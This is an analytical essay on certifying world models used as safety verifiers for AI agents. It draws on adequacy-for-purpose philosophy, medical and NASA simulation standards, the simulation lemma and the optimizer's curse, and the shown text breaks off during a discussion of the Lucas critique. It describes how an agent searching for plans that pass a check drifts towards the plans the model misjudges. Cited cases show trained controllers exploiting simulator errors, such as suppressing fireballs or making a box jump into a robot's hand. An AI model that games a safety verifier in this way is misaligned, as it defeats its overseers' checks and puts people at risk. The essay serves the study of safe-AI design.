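# Whether a world model can be certified as adequate when an open-ended AI agent determines the questions it must answer

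## What does it mean to trust a model for a purpose?

A world model predicts what follows from an action in a given situation. In some proposals for safe AI, a checking procedure consults a world model before an AI agent acts and blocks the action if the predicted outcome is unacceptable. The check can be no better than the model's predictions, so somebody has to decide whether the model is good enough to rely on.

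Engineers routinely make decisions of this kind about simulations, following written standards, and they begin by stating what the simulation is for. That step is difficult when an AI agent forms its own plans, because the plans determine which predictions the checker will need, and nobody can list all the plans in advance. Whether anyone can certify a world model as adequate under these conditions depends partly on what "adequate" means, which philosophers of science have defined fairly exactly.

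### Why a false model can be good enough

The London Underground map would be of little use to a surveyor, because it straightens the lines, evens out the gaps between stations and leaves out most of what is above ground. Passengers rightly trust it for choosing a train, because it correctly shows the order of the stations and where lines meet. But it is a poor guide to whether to walk instead, because it doesn't show how far apart stations are. For example, passengers can't tell from the map that Leicester Square and Covent Garden are less than 300 metres apart.

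Most scientific models are in a similar position. The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) points out in *Model Evaluation* that modellers usually know from the outset that their model is false as a description of the thing modelled, because it contains idealisations, simplifications and sometimes fictional entities. A modeller may deliberately leave out a process that she knows is occurring, to see how much difference it makes. Asking whether such a model is true doesn't help, because we already know it isn't.

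Parker argues that a model should be judged by whether it serves a stated purpose, a view known as adequacy-for-purpose. The rival view judges a model by how accurately and completely it represents its target, the thing it is a model of, with a perfect replica as the ideal. Parker can still value accurate representation, and even count it as a purpose in its own right when somebody wants it, but she denies that it is the standard for every model.

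### What a successful test supports

When a model passes a test, it is not obvious what gains support. In her half of *Confirmation and Climate Models* (Lloyd and Parker, 2009), Elisabeth Lloyd argued that the climate model itself does, and that the support accumulates. A model that matches observed ocean temperatures and, separately, observed air pressures is better supported than a model that matches only one of them. One of her examples is the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower and upper atmosphere. Modellers do not use that measurement when they develop their models, so a good match cannot come from tuning.

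Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, replied that these matches might confirm hypotheses about what the model is adequate for, and not the model itself. She conceded that this distinction may sound trivial, but her 2020 article explains that it matters because people who think a good match has confirmed "the model" come to trust its other results too, including those its idealisations have distorted.

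The two positions are closer than they look, since Lloyd also says that modellers and users judge a representation relative to their purposes. They differ over whether success at one task is a reason to trust the model at another. Gleckler and colleagues, whom Lloyd cites, compared a large group of climate models with several data sets and found that in most cases a model's accuracy on one variable did not guarantee equal accuracy on another. Lloyd infers that success on a second variable is therefore new information. That seems right, but the finding is an equally good reason for caution about a third variable that nobody has checked. A certificate has to address that variable if users are going to ask about it.

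The hypothesis to test has the form "this model is adequate for this purpose", and the purpose must be stated in detail. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) gives the example that a certain climate model, started from certain initial conditions, is adequate for predicting changes in mean surface temperature to within 0.5 degrees over the next fifty years under a certain emission scenario. This hypothesis specifies a quantity, a tolerance, a period and a scenario. It also determines which data count as evidence. Past temperatures probably do. A match with past rainfall, even a perfect one, counts only if scientists understand how changes in rainfall relate to changes in temperature.

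Climate scientists have judged the same model differently for different purposes. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) recounts that when they doubted some of the models in CMIP6, a large international comparison of climate models, they gave those models less weight or excluded them when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

### One use and a type of use

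Parker uses "purpose" to mean a goal, often to know something, such as whether a flood will come. Even when the final aim is practical, the model usually serves it by supplying knowledge. In her example from the Netherlands, Haasnoot and colleagues built a computer model of the water system in the Rhine delta. The practical aim was flood protection and a supply of fresh water, and the model's narrower purpose was to predict roughly what various water policies would lead to.

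Parker then distinguishes two senses of "adequate". A model is adequate *in an instance* if that use of it achieves the purpose. It is adequate *for a type of use* if the purpose is very likely to be achieved whenever someone uses the model in that way. She leaves open how likely "very likely" is, which depends on the stakes. A model can be adequate in one sense but not the other. A climate scientist might use a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950 and reach the right answer, even though the same method would often mislead her about other changes in the climate. Her model was adequate in that instance, but that doesn't justify certifying it, because a certificate is about future uses.

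Her example of a type of use is a simulation of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near. The purpose is to predict whether the surge at particular places on the US coast will pass preset danger levels within a 48-hour forecast period. The users are forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, who follow a set method in their usual circumstances, which include working computers and a climate like today's. If the climate changes, the model may no longer be adequate for that use, even if the model and the forecasters haven't changed.

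Adequacy in this sense is a relation among several things. The model has to suit its target, its user, the method of use, the surrounding circumstances and the purpose, all jointly. Parker gives examples of models that fail on each of the less obvious counts:

- A delicate physical model for teaching stops working because the room vibrates.
- A set of very accurate equations explains nothing to its users, because they are too complex for anyone to see what matters in them.
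- A predictive model contains an idealisation that amplifies common errors in the starting data. With another way of estimating the starting data, the same model might do well.

For Parker, a verdict that a model is inadequate covers only the context of use being assessed, and it leaves open what to repair. Parker gives this reply to the objection that such verdicts blame good models for other people's failings. If a model fails with one method, changing the method may be easier than changing the model. Similarly, with an AI agent, one can try to improve the world model or restrict what the agent does.

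### How one tests for adequacy

The most straightforward evidence comes from testing the model on a sample of the uses in question. For example, an evaluator can have a model predict the output of certain wind turbines many times and count how often the predictions are accurate enough. The evidence is stronger when the sample is larger and drawn at random, since a sample chosen another way may be unusually easy or hard.

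Often it is impossible or undesirable to test a model directly on the task it is meant for. No one would wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to learn whether a model of the fallout works. The evaluator may instead test the model on something similar, such as the spread of other materials in other places. How well these tests support using the model for the reactor depends on how similar the cases are. If the test sites were flat and the reactor stands among hills, success at the test sites is weak support. Parker says it can be quite hard to tell how strongly success in one context supports using a model in another.

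Haasnoot and colleagues had this problem with the Rhine model because it had to cover several possible climates, at most one of which will occur. They tested one component against past years by checking whether it put water levels in key lakes on the correct side of the thresholds where serious damage begins. They also changed the dikes in the model and asked whether experts and stakeholders found the resulting fall in flood damage plausible. This second check compares the model with what people expect, which is a much weaker test than comparing it with what happens. Parker also notes that the team did not explain why passing these checks was enough.

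Parker observes that a model may predict well because its errors are small or because larger errors mostly cancel. The output can look the same in both cases, so passing a test can mislead in this way too. Cancellation is fine for the purpose at hand, but it gives less reason to expect success under new conditions, where the errors may stop offsetting each other. An evaluator who wants to extend a certificate to those conditions therefore needs to know why the model predicts well.

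All this can make a confident verdict hard to reach. Roughly for this reason, the philosopher Joel Katzav has proposed that we stop assessing climate models for adequacy-for-purpose and ask only whether their results are real possibilities, meaning very roughly that we have no good reason to rule them out. Parker replies that this still assesses adequacy for a purpose, but one that is easier to meet. Evidence that does not support the claim one hoped for may support a more modest claim that is still useful. Sometimes it supports neither, and she regards that as a limit of our knowledge that no theory of evaluation can remove.

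### A world model as a safety check

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Each design has a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are unacceptable, or how probable they are allowed to be. The verifier is a procedure that uses the world model to check an action or policy against the safety specification. A policy is a rule that selects actions based on what the system has observed and done so far.

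In the formal version, the world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π and a world model *m*. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

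The letter *m* appears in that expression and the real world does not. What the verifier establishes is a conditional: *if* the world behaves in a way the model allows, the policy meets the specification to the stated degree. Even a flawless proof leaves the "if" untouched. (The guarantee also depends on the specification capturing what people really find unacceptable, which is a separate difficulty.)

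Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. They say the right level of detail depends on the safety specification and the system's context of use, and they do not ask for a complete model of the world. This amounts to adequacy-for-purpose, though they don't use that term.

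They also give a simple calculation of how model error weakens a guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that a policy meets its specification over *n* steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the policy should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this is about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million. These are lower bounds, since a wrong prediction need not lead to harm, but they show that the guarantee depends heavily on ε. The value of ε is specific to a type of use, because it describes how often the model errs in the situations that *this* system will get into. Tests in other situations can't establish it without an argument that those situations are similar.

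### The water-treatment plant

Suppose an AI agent runs a water-treatment plant, and a verifier checks each of its plans with a simulator of the plant. The safety specification requires that water leaving the plant contain enough chlorine to kill germs but not so much that it harms people. Engineers have validated the simulator by comparing its predictions with measurements at the chlorine doses operators normally use, which are between 1 and 3 milligrams per litre.

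A *query* is a question to the world model about how likely an outcome is if the agent carries out a particular action or plan in a particular situation. For instance, how likely is chlorine at the outlet to exceed the limit if the dose goes from 2 to 2.5 milligrams, with the river at its usual temperature and the pumps at their usual rate? The *query class* is the set of queries for which somebody has certified the model. The *validation domain* is the range of conditions in which somebody has compared the model's predictions with observations. The query class may extend somewhat beyond the validation domain, but every extension needs an argument like the one needed to apply results from the flat test site to the hills.

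While human operators ran the plant and adjusted only the dose, the engineers could keep the two close together. The agent can also reroute the flow, order other chemicals and write control software. It may do any of this just to save electricity, without malice.

Suppose the simulator leaves out a length of pipe and makes up for it with a chlorine decay rate that is slightly too high. On the usual route the two errors cancel, and its predictions agree with the measurements. If the agent reroutes the water around that pipe, only the wrong decay rate remains, and the simulator will predict less chlorine at the outlet than there is. The verifier could then approve a dose that is too high. A new chemical may be worse. If it makes the water more alkaline, the same amount of chlorine kills germs less effectively, and a simulator that tracks only the amount will miss this. The simulator may have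 no way to represent new control software, in which case the verifier cannot pose the query.

The agent is an *open-ended* AI system, meaning that nobody can list its possible plans at the time of certification. The engineers know some of what it can do, but not the combinations it will come up with. People have certified things before without knowing their eventual use. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy-for-purpose can stop being a good tool for evaluation when some people generate data and others use them. Her argument concerns data sets, not simulators, but the engineers at the plant are similarly cut off from the agent that determines how their simulator is used.

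The engineers could certify the simulator for predicting chlorine at the outlet, for doses of 1 to 3 milligrams, on the normal route and with the normal chemicals. They have evidence for that purpose, but the verifier would lack trustworthy answers about much of what the agent may propose. They could instead certify it for predicting the effects of anything the agent might do to the plant. That would serve the verifier, but the engineers cannot draw a representative sample from uses they cannot describe. Certifying it for predicting whether the water stays safe would limit it to a single outcome, but that outcome depends on every pipe, chemical and line of software within the agent's reach. Researchers disagree about how broad a world model for such a check should be, so it is unclear which purpose the engineers would have to certify this simulator for.

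## How do engineers certify a simulation for one stated use?

The engineers at the water-treatment plant would find plenty of guidance on certifying their simulator for the usual chlorine doses. Some of it comes from medicine, where companies sometimes offer a simulation as part of their evidence that a device is safe. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40 (short for "verification and validation"), a standard for judging such simulations.

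Engineers try to establish a model's *credibility*, which *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) defines as trust in its predictions for one particular use. Credibility is close to Parker's adequacy for a type of use, but it depends on what the evidence justifies people in believing about the model, rather than on whether the model would in fact succeed.

### Writing down the question

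Engineers who follow V&V 40 begin with a *question of interest*, the decision or concern to settle. They then write down the *context of use*, which states what the model will predict, how people will use the predictions to answer the question, and what other evidence, such as bench tests or clinical trials, they will have.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) borrowed these steps for a draft guidance on AI models, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The guidance illustrates them with an invented drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to send low-risk participants home, so the question of interest is which participants are at low risk. In the context of use, an AI model predicts each participant's risk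 from lab values and other baseline data, and that prediction alone determines who goes home.

At the plant, the question might be whether the water will stay within its chlorine limits after a dose change. The context of use would limit the simulator to predicting chlorine at the outlet in normal operation. It would also specify that the verifier approves or blocks the change based on that prediction alone.

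### How much evidence the model needs

The engineers next rate the *model risk*, which is the possibility that relying on the model leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. It combines *model influence*, which is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence*, which is how bad the result could be if the decision is wrong. *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps* (Goodin and Taskin, 2026) rates each of these as low, medium or high. Two lows give a risk score of 1, and each step up in either rating adds a point, up to 5.

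The drug trial rates high on both influence and consequence. The FDA contrasts it with a factory where an AI system inspects images of vials to see whether they contain the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But staff also measure a sample from every batch, which makes the AI system's influence low and the overall risk medium.

The FDA wants companies to judge the consequence without regard to how they use the model, so a company that wants a lower risk rating has to rely on the model less. The plant's simulator would score 5 if unsafe water counts as a severe consequence, because the verifier has no other evidence. A separate chlorine sensor that closes the outlet valve would lower the score, even if nobody improved the simulator.

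The higher the risk, the more rigorous the evidence has to be. V&V 40 lists *credibility factors*, and engineers set a goal for each one before they collect the evidence. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (2019) explains that the standard helps engineers decide how rigorous the checks should be, not how to carry them out.

Engineers make two main kinds of checks. *Verification* establishes that the computer solves the model's equations correctly, which is different from what the verifier does in a safe-AI design. Engineers run the code on problems with known exact solutions, and they divide space and time more finely to see how much the answer changes. *Validation* compares the model with measurements, which is necessary because a simulator can solve its equations perfectly and still omit a length of pipe. Viceconti and colleagues insist that there is no validation without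 such data.

How accurate a simulation must be can depend on the safety margin. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* (2017) discusses a simulation of blood flowing through a nozzle, used to check whether shear stress, the force of layers of fluid sliding past each other, stays low enough to avoid damaging red blood cells. The paper proposes comparing the model's error with the gap between the predicted stress and the level that damages cells. If the prediction is far below that level, a fairly large error is acceptable. The paper also acknowledges that deciding whether a model is validated enough is often subjective, even when people have quantified the uncertainties rigorously.

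### One pump, two uses

*Assessing Computational Model Credibility Using a Risk-Based Framework* (Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues, 2019) applies V&V 40 to a generic centrifugal blood pump. Such a pump can rupture red blood cells (haemolysis), and the question of interest was whether it would cause an acceptable amount of haemolysis for its intended use. The paper covers two uses of the same simulation. Goodin, who co-wrote the paper, retells the example in detail with Taskin.

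In one use, the pump supports a patient during heart surgery. Engineers use the simulation to find the two combinations of flow and speed likely to cause the most haemolysis. They then run blood through the real pump under those two conditions and a third with low flow. The simulation helps them choose what to measure, and the laboratory measurements can then inform the decision.

In the other use, surgeons implant the pump to assist a failing heart, and it runs at flows of 2 to 6 litres per minute and speeds of 2,500 to 3,500 revolutions per minute. Engineers also want the simulation to predict haemolysis under two extreme conditions for which they have no blood tests. Model influence is high because engineers must judge the pump under those conditions from the simulation alone. The consequence is also high, because a patient whose pump damages too much blood may need another operation.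 The risk score is 5.

To meet the higher bar, the engineers measured flow velocities inside the pump with a blood-like fluid, and haemolysis with pig or human blood. They repeated both experiments five times under each of the three conditions. They set the acceptable level of haemolysis at that of a pump already on the market. They also calculated how uncertainty about inputs such as viscosity and speed carries over to the predictions.

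The haemolysis model in such work is usually an empirical formula:

D = A · τᵝ · tᵅ

D is the relative change in haemoglobin concentration after one pass through the pump, τ is the shear stress, and t is how long the blood is exposed to it. The constants A, α and β come from experiments. Published values differ, and modellers typically adjust them until the predictions agree with laboratory results, so agreement with those same results would be weak evidence for the model. For AI models, the FDA asks companies to test on data independent of the data used to develop them.

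In the example, haemolysis was acceptable under the first tested condition, but under the other two the uncertainty extended past the limit. The engineers accepted the prediction for one of the two untested conditions, assuming that the model's error and the experimental uncertainty would be similar to those under the first tested condition. They found the prediction for the other not credible. The simulation therefore didn't qualify for the pump's whole operating range, and Goodin and Taskin suggest animal tests or a comparison with a marketed pump to cover the rest of that range.

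The haemolysis figures are hypothetical, so the example shows how engineers reason under the standard but not how well the simulation predicts. The weakest step is the assumption they relied on to accept an untested condition. That assumption may well be reasonable, but no blood test under that condition supports it.

### When the use goes beyond the tests

Engineers call the conditions in which people will use a model its *application domain*. For the plant's simulator, these are the situations and actions that the query class covers. The application domain may lie entirely inside the validation domain, partly overlap it, or lie outside it. The untested pump conditions fall outside the validation domain, so a prediction about them is an extrapolation.

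V&V 40 has a separate step for this problem, in which engineers assess *applicability*, or how relevant the validation is to the context of use. Viceconti and colleagues describe two possible gaps. The inputs may differ, as when the tests cover one range of blood pressures and the patients have another. The outputs may also differ, because the quantity of interest can be impossible to measure directly. In their example, engineers want to predict how bone will remodel around a hip implant, but they validate the model by measuring strain in a synthetic bone on a bench. The intended use also covers the range of anatomies, bone tissues and loads that doctors see in patients.

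Viceconti and colleagues, like Parker, base confidence on how close the tests are to the intended use. This works best when "close" has a clear meaning. A chlorine dose of 3.2 milligrams per litre is close to a tested dose of 3. It is much harder to say how close a new chemical is to chlorine, particularly if the simulator has no input for it.

A close match on a few inputs isn't enough either, as another of Goodin and Taskin's cases illustrates. A team simulated blood flow in a heart with an implanted pump, to help engineers choose the pump's speed. Animal tests and clinical trials would follow, so model influence was low and the risk medium. The team identified the inputs that most affected the results, including heart rate and the fraction of blood the heart ejects with each beat, and varied them in six validation experiments. The simulation matched the experiments best in the middle of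 the operating range and worst at high pump speed, even though the heart rate and ejected fraction were within the range under consideration.

### How NASA and the FDA do it

NASA first issued its *Standard for Models and Simulations* in interim form in 2006, and the current version (2024) applies to more than one kind of device. Each programme or project defines its own acceptance criteria, which a technical authority at NASA must approve. According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, by the software company Validas, the standard contains 43 requirements and grades evidence from 0 (insufficient) to 4. For the top grade in validation, all the model's outputs must compare well with data from the real system across its full operation. NASA's revised handbook for the standard (2025) adds guidance on AI models and an appendix on statements of use.

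The engineering software company ESRD objects that the ASME and NASA standards are about process, so an organisation can carry out all the right activities and still not know how large the error is for the quantity that matters to its decision. In the pump example, the engineers partly avoided this problem by estimating errors for haemolysis, and they rejected one prediction as a result. But the objection still applies to the untested condition they accepted, where they had to assume the size of the error.

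The FDA has separate guidance for physical simulations and for AI. Its final guidance on simulations, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and includes recommendations for using V&V 40. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, it does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, so it would not cover a world model learned purely from data.

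The 2025 guidance covers AI, but only for decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* (Henderson) describes it as still a draft, and its recommendations are not binding. FDA took the question of interest, context of use and model risk from V&V 40, although ASME developed that standard for physics-based models. It then added four steps: plan the assessment, carry it out, document the results and any departures from the plan, and decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use. If a person will work with the model, FDA wants companies to evaluate the two together.

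### What people settle in advance

In all these procedures somebody writes the question before anyone judges the evidence. The engineering association NAFEMS points out that setting the credibility requirements before running the simulation also limits the scope of the work. Nobody has to keep to the original question, however. Slides on the IMAG wiki, a site hosted by the US National Institutes of Health, advise engineers who can't achieve their plan to consider redefining the context of use, which changes the risk and therefore the thresholds. When a model falls short, FDA lets a company:

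- bring in other evidence, so that less depends on the model;
- test the model more rigorously or add data to its development;
- introduce controls that reduce the risk;
- change the modelling approach;
- reject or revise the context of use.

The pump's makers could use the last option to drop the condition that failed from the pump's operating range. That would reasonably follow Parker's advice to fall back on a more modest claim. But people make that revision, and they can reconsider the risk and evidence before anyone relies on the model for the new use.

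The procedures also depend on a bounded range of inputs. For the pump, this is a range of flows and speeds, and the nozzle simulation was meant for just two flow conditions. The world can still move outside the range. A kinked tube can cause serious haemolysis in a pump that normally causes little. FDA is concerned about data drift, where an AI model in use receives inputs unlike those in its training data. It recommends that companies monitor performance throughout the model's use and decide in advance what will trigger a retest. Some may have to repeat parts of the original assessment. (Engineers who keep validating a "digital twin", a simulation they update from a real system, go further in this direction.)

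It is less clear whether engineers search for inputs on which the model errs. They do look for difficult conditions, and the pump team used the simulation to find and test the two that seemed likely to cause the most haemolysis. This search finds where the pump would do badly if the simulation is right, but it can easily miss a setting where the simulation underestimates haemolysis. Neither the steps of V&V 40, as Viceconti and colleagues describe them, nor FDA's seven steps for AI include a search for the model's worst errors. The omission matters less in ordinary use. A patient who climbs the stairs changes the flow through her pump, but the simulation's errors about that flow don't influence her decision to climb them.

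## What changes when an AI agent chooses the questions?

Unlike the patient with the heart pump, the agent at the water-treatment plant can do only what the verifier approves, so an error in the simulator can determine which plan goes ahead.

Three things change for the engineers. First, they don't know the queries when they certify the simulator. Second, the agent's policy determines how often each kind of query comes up. Third, an agent that searches for plans that will pass tends to find those whose risk the simulator underestimates. These changes are best considered separately because engineers can cope fairly well with unknown queries alone.

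### Queries that nobody has seen yet

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center don't know which storms they will run through their surge model next year. This doesn't rule out certifying the model, as long as next year's storms come from much the same climate as the test storms.

The statistics are simple when a fixed process generates the queries. Suppose engineers test a model on 3,000 queries drawn at random from that process and find no serious errors. If the model made serious errors on at least one query in a thousand, the chance of this result would be at most about 5 percent, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. The engineers can be fairly confident that the error rate is lower, even though they haven't seen the future queries.

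This reasoning requires the test queries and the later ones to come from the same source. They may not if an open-ended agent chooses the later ones, because it could ask about a new chemical, which a sample of operators' decisions can't contain. The agent may also change how often familiar queries come up. This change is harder to notice because the engineers may have tested every condition involved.

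### Errors matter where the agent goes

Most plans take many steps, and small errors add up. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, gives an upper limit on their total effect. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards, but a version for safety is easy to derive.

The lemma measures error by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that, for every situation and action, the simulator's distribution over what happens next is within distance e of the true one. If e is 0.001, the simulator's probability for any next event is off by at most 0.1 percentage points.

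Now imagine running the plant and the simulator side by side for H steps, with the same agent and the same starting point. When two distributions are within e of each other, one can pair their random draws so that they differ with probability at most e. So if the plant and the simulator have agreed up to now, they diverge at the next step with probability at most e. The chance that they diverge at any of the H steps is at most the sum of these chances, H·e. If they never diverge, harm occurs in both or in neither. Hence:

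|true probability of harm − predicted probability of harm| ≤ H·e

With e = 0.001 and H = 50, the prediction is off by at most H·e, or 5 percentage points. The exact limit is 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ, or 4.9 points, and Dalrymple and colleagues use the same calculation for their guarantee. The difference matters for long plans, because H·e eventually passes 100 percent. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) corrects this kind of overestimate in the original lemma by tracking how much probability has drifted at each step.

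Five points may well be too many. If the safety specification allows a 1 percent chance of harm over the 50 steps, a plan with a predicted risk of zero could still break it. To rule that out, the engineers would need e to be 0.0002 or less across all situations and actions, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this maximum error is hard to assess in practice.

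Tests usually yield an average error instead. Suppose the plant's log covers 10,000 hours, and for ten of them the water took the bypass around the pipe that the simulator omits. If the simulator is exactly right about the usual route and completely wrong about the bypass, its average error over the log is 0.001. If human operators keep using the bypass for one hour in a thousand, the limit for a 50-hour plan is still 5 points. But if the agent discovers that the bypass saves electricity and uses it from the first hour, the error at that step is 1 and the predicted risk may be off by 100 points, even though the simulator's average error on the log is still 0.001.

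Smaller changes can also make the guarantee uninformative. If no situation is more than C times as common under the agent as it was in the log, the limit becomes C·H·e. With the figures above, the limit reaches 100 percent when C is 20.

The average that counts is the one over situations the agent itself gets into. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves the lemma in this form, with the average taken over what the policy does inside the model. This is useful, because engineers can run the agent in the simulator to see where it would go. To learn how wrong the simulator is there, they still need measurements from the plant. (It makes no difference that the agent remembers earlier steps, since *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves a version for policies that depend on their whole history.)

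An experiment with simulated robot arms suggests how much the source of a world model's training data matters. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to predict the results of a robot's actions, using 1,500 runs by the robot's original policy. They then improved the policy by practice inside the video model, after which it succeeded in 75.8 percent of trials, averaged over two sets of tasks. Training the video model on 1,000 more runs by the original policy raised success to only 77.5 percent, while using 1,000 runs by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5 percent. Before that update to the video model, the policy's success inside the model could keep rising while its success in the test environment lagged behind.

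### The plan that looks safest

An agent could accidentally reach situations where its world model is inaccurate. It is more likely to reach them if it chooses plans by their predicted results.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses what happens when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest is probably too high, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked. In the paper's simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average.

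Suppose the agent at the plant has 1,000 plans, each with a 3 percent chance of producing unsafe water. The simulator's estimates of this risk have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The lowest of 1,000 such errors is on average about 3.24 standard deviations below zero. The plan that looks safest therefore appears to have a risk of about 1.4 percent, which is 1.6 points too low.

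The harm here comes from comparing the estimated risk with a limit, not from the choice itself, since all the plans are equally risky. If the specification allows a risk of 2 percent, the verifier should reject every plan, but a plan picked at random has about a 2.3 percent chance of passing. Out of 1,000 plans, about 23 will pass, and the agent needs only one of them.

These figures depend on the assumptions. Plans that use the same equipment tend to share errors, and an agent can't gain by searching among plans if the simulator is equally wrong about all of them. If the plans really do differ in risk, more of the winner's lead is genuine. Smith and Winkler's correction of 2007 confirms that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. (They had to issue it because of an error in their own simulation model.)

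But assuming that all the errors are the same size makes the simulator look better than it is. Suppose ten of the 1,000 plans use the bypass, and the errors for those ten have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The plan that looks safest will then be one of those ten roughly three times out of four. Searching for low predicted risk leads the agent towards plans for which the data are thin, because the errors are largest there.

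Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision-maker adjusts each estimate towards what she would have expected beforehand, and adjusts noisier estimates more. If the true risks vary among plans about as much as the errors do, she should halve a plan's apparent advantage. To do this she needs to know roughly how large the errors are, and that may be unknown for a plan unlike any the engineers have tested.

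### Exploits in learned simulators

An agent that trains inside a simulator effectively does the search for errors that the engineering standards leave out, and its training rewards it for the errors it finds. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described an early case in *World Models* (2018), where neural networks learned to imitate a video game from 10,000 games played with random moves. In the game, monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player scores by staying alive. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a controller entirely inside this imitation, reasoning that a world model "sufficiently accurate for its purpose" could replace the game.

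In their first experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters from shooting at all. If a fireball began to form, the controller put it out by moving in a way that wouldn't work in the real game.

They also varied how random the imitation was. With the randomness almost off, controllers survived for an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the imitation, but only 193 in the game, where random moves scored 210. At that setting the imitation's monsters failed to shoot whatever the player did, so the high score was not purely the result of clever search. With more randomness, a controller scored 918 in the imitation and 1,092 in the game, well above the 750 that counts as solving it. A false model can therefore be good enough to train on, but scores in the imitation gave little indication of which version was.

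World models have grown much larger since then, but agents still exploit them. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to lift a box by its handle, using a 1.4-billion-parameter world model that had learned from 16.5 hours of recordings of the real robot. In one exploit, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose, and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

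Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded the results, and trained the model further on those recordings. After seven rounds and 4.4 hours of new recordings, a policy trained in the repaired model lifted the real box in eight of ten attempts. This is good evidence that engineers can repair a model once an agent has exposed where it fails. But the method requires someone to carry out the bad plan. That does little harm when a robot misses a box, but nobody should test a chlorine dose this way on a town's water supply.

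*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) tries to avoid real trials by asking people which of two imagined runs looks more physically plausible. In a test on a small maze, a program that knew the right answers stood in for the human judges, and 1,600 comparisons raised the share of steps that the model predicted correctly from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. The method is meant for errors that people would easily spot, such as an agent passing through a wall. The paper explicitly excludes subtler physics such as fluid dynamics, so the method would probably not reveal a chlorine decay rate that is slightly too high.

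Exploitation is more serious in some settings than in others. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares the rewards a learned model predicted with those the agent actually received on the Acrobot Swingup task, and finds only small differences. The paper suggests this is because the agent looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. This result is somewhat reassuring for the plant if the agent adjusts the dose every few minutes, but less so if it plans a month of maintenance.

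*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when an agent can vary the probabilities of its actions slightly in any direction, a world model must rank some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. A model therefore can't miss only some of the differences between policies and rank the rest correctly. The theorem covers worlds with finitely many situations and actions. It doesn't imply that an agent will find such a pair or that the mistake is large, and the paper describes small, rare reversals as unlikely to matter for safety. The paper also shows that if the model's error per step is small and the plan is short enough, no reversal can exceed a chosen size.

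### When people adjust to the policy

So far the plant has behaved the same way no matter who runs it, and only the simulator has been wrong. Economists had already encountered a different problem, in which a model that fits the past well stops fitting because the policy has changed.

Robert Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the large economic models of his day made good short-term forecasts, but that this was no reason to trust their predictions about the effects of new policies. These models' equations summarise how people decide what to buy, produce and invest, and those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do. If the government changes its policy and people notice, they will decide differently, and the old equations will no longer describe their decisions.

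One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose a producer sees the price of her goods go up and can't tell whether demand for them has grown or all prices are rising. She produces somewhat more, in case demand has grown. While policy stays fairly steady, an economist will find that unexpectedly high inflation consistently goes with high output. A government might then try to raise output permanently by keeping inflation high. Once producers expect the higher inflation, they stop responding to it, and the extra output disappears while inflation stays high.

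Lucas also calculated how large the error could be for a tax credit on investment. Economists had estimated the credit's effect by assuming that firms would treat any tax change as permanent. But firms that know the credit comes and goes hurry to invest while it lasts. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, he calculated an effect about 4.5 times the standard estimate, though he expected a more realistic model to give a somewhat smaller figure. Other economists have questioned whether shifts of this kind explain the rise of both inflation and unemployment in the 1970s, so we can't tell from the logic of the argument alone how much it matters in a given case.

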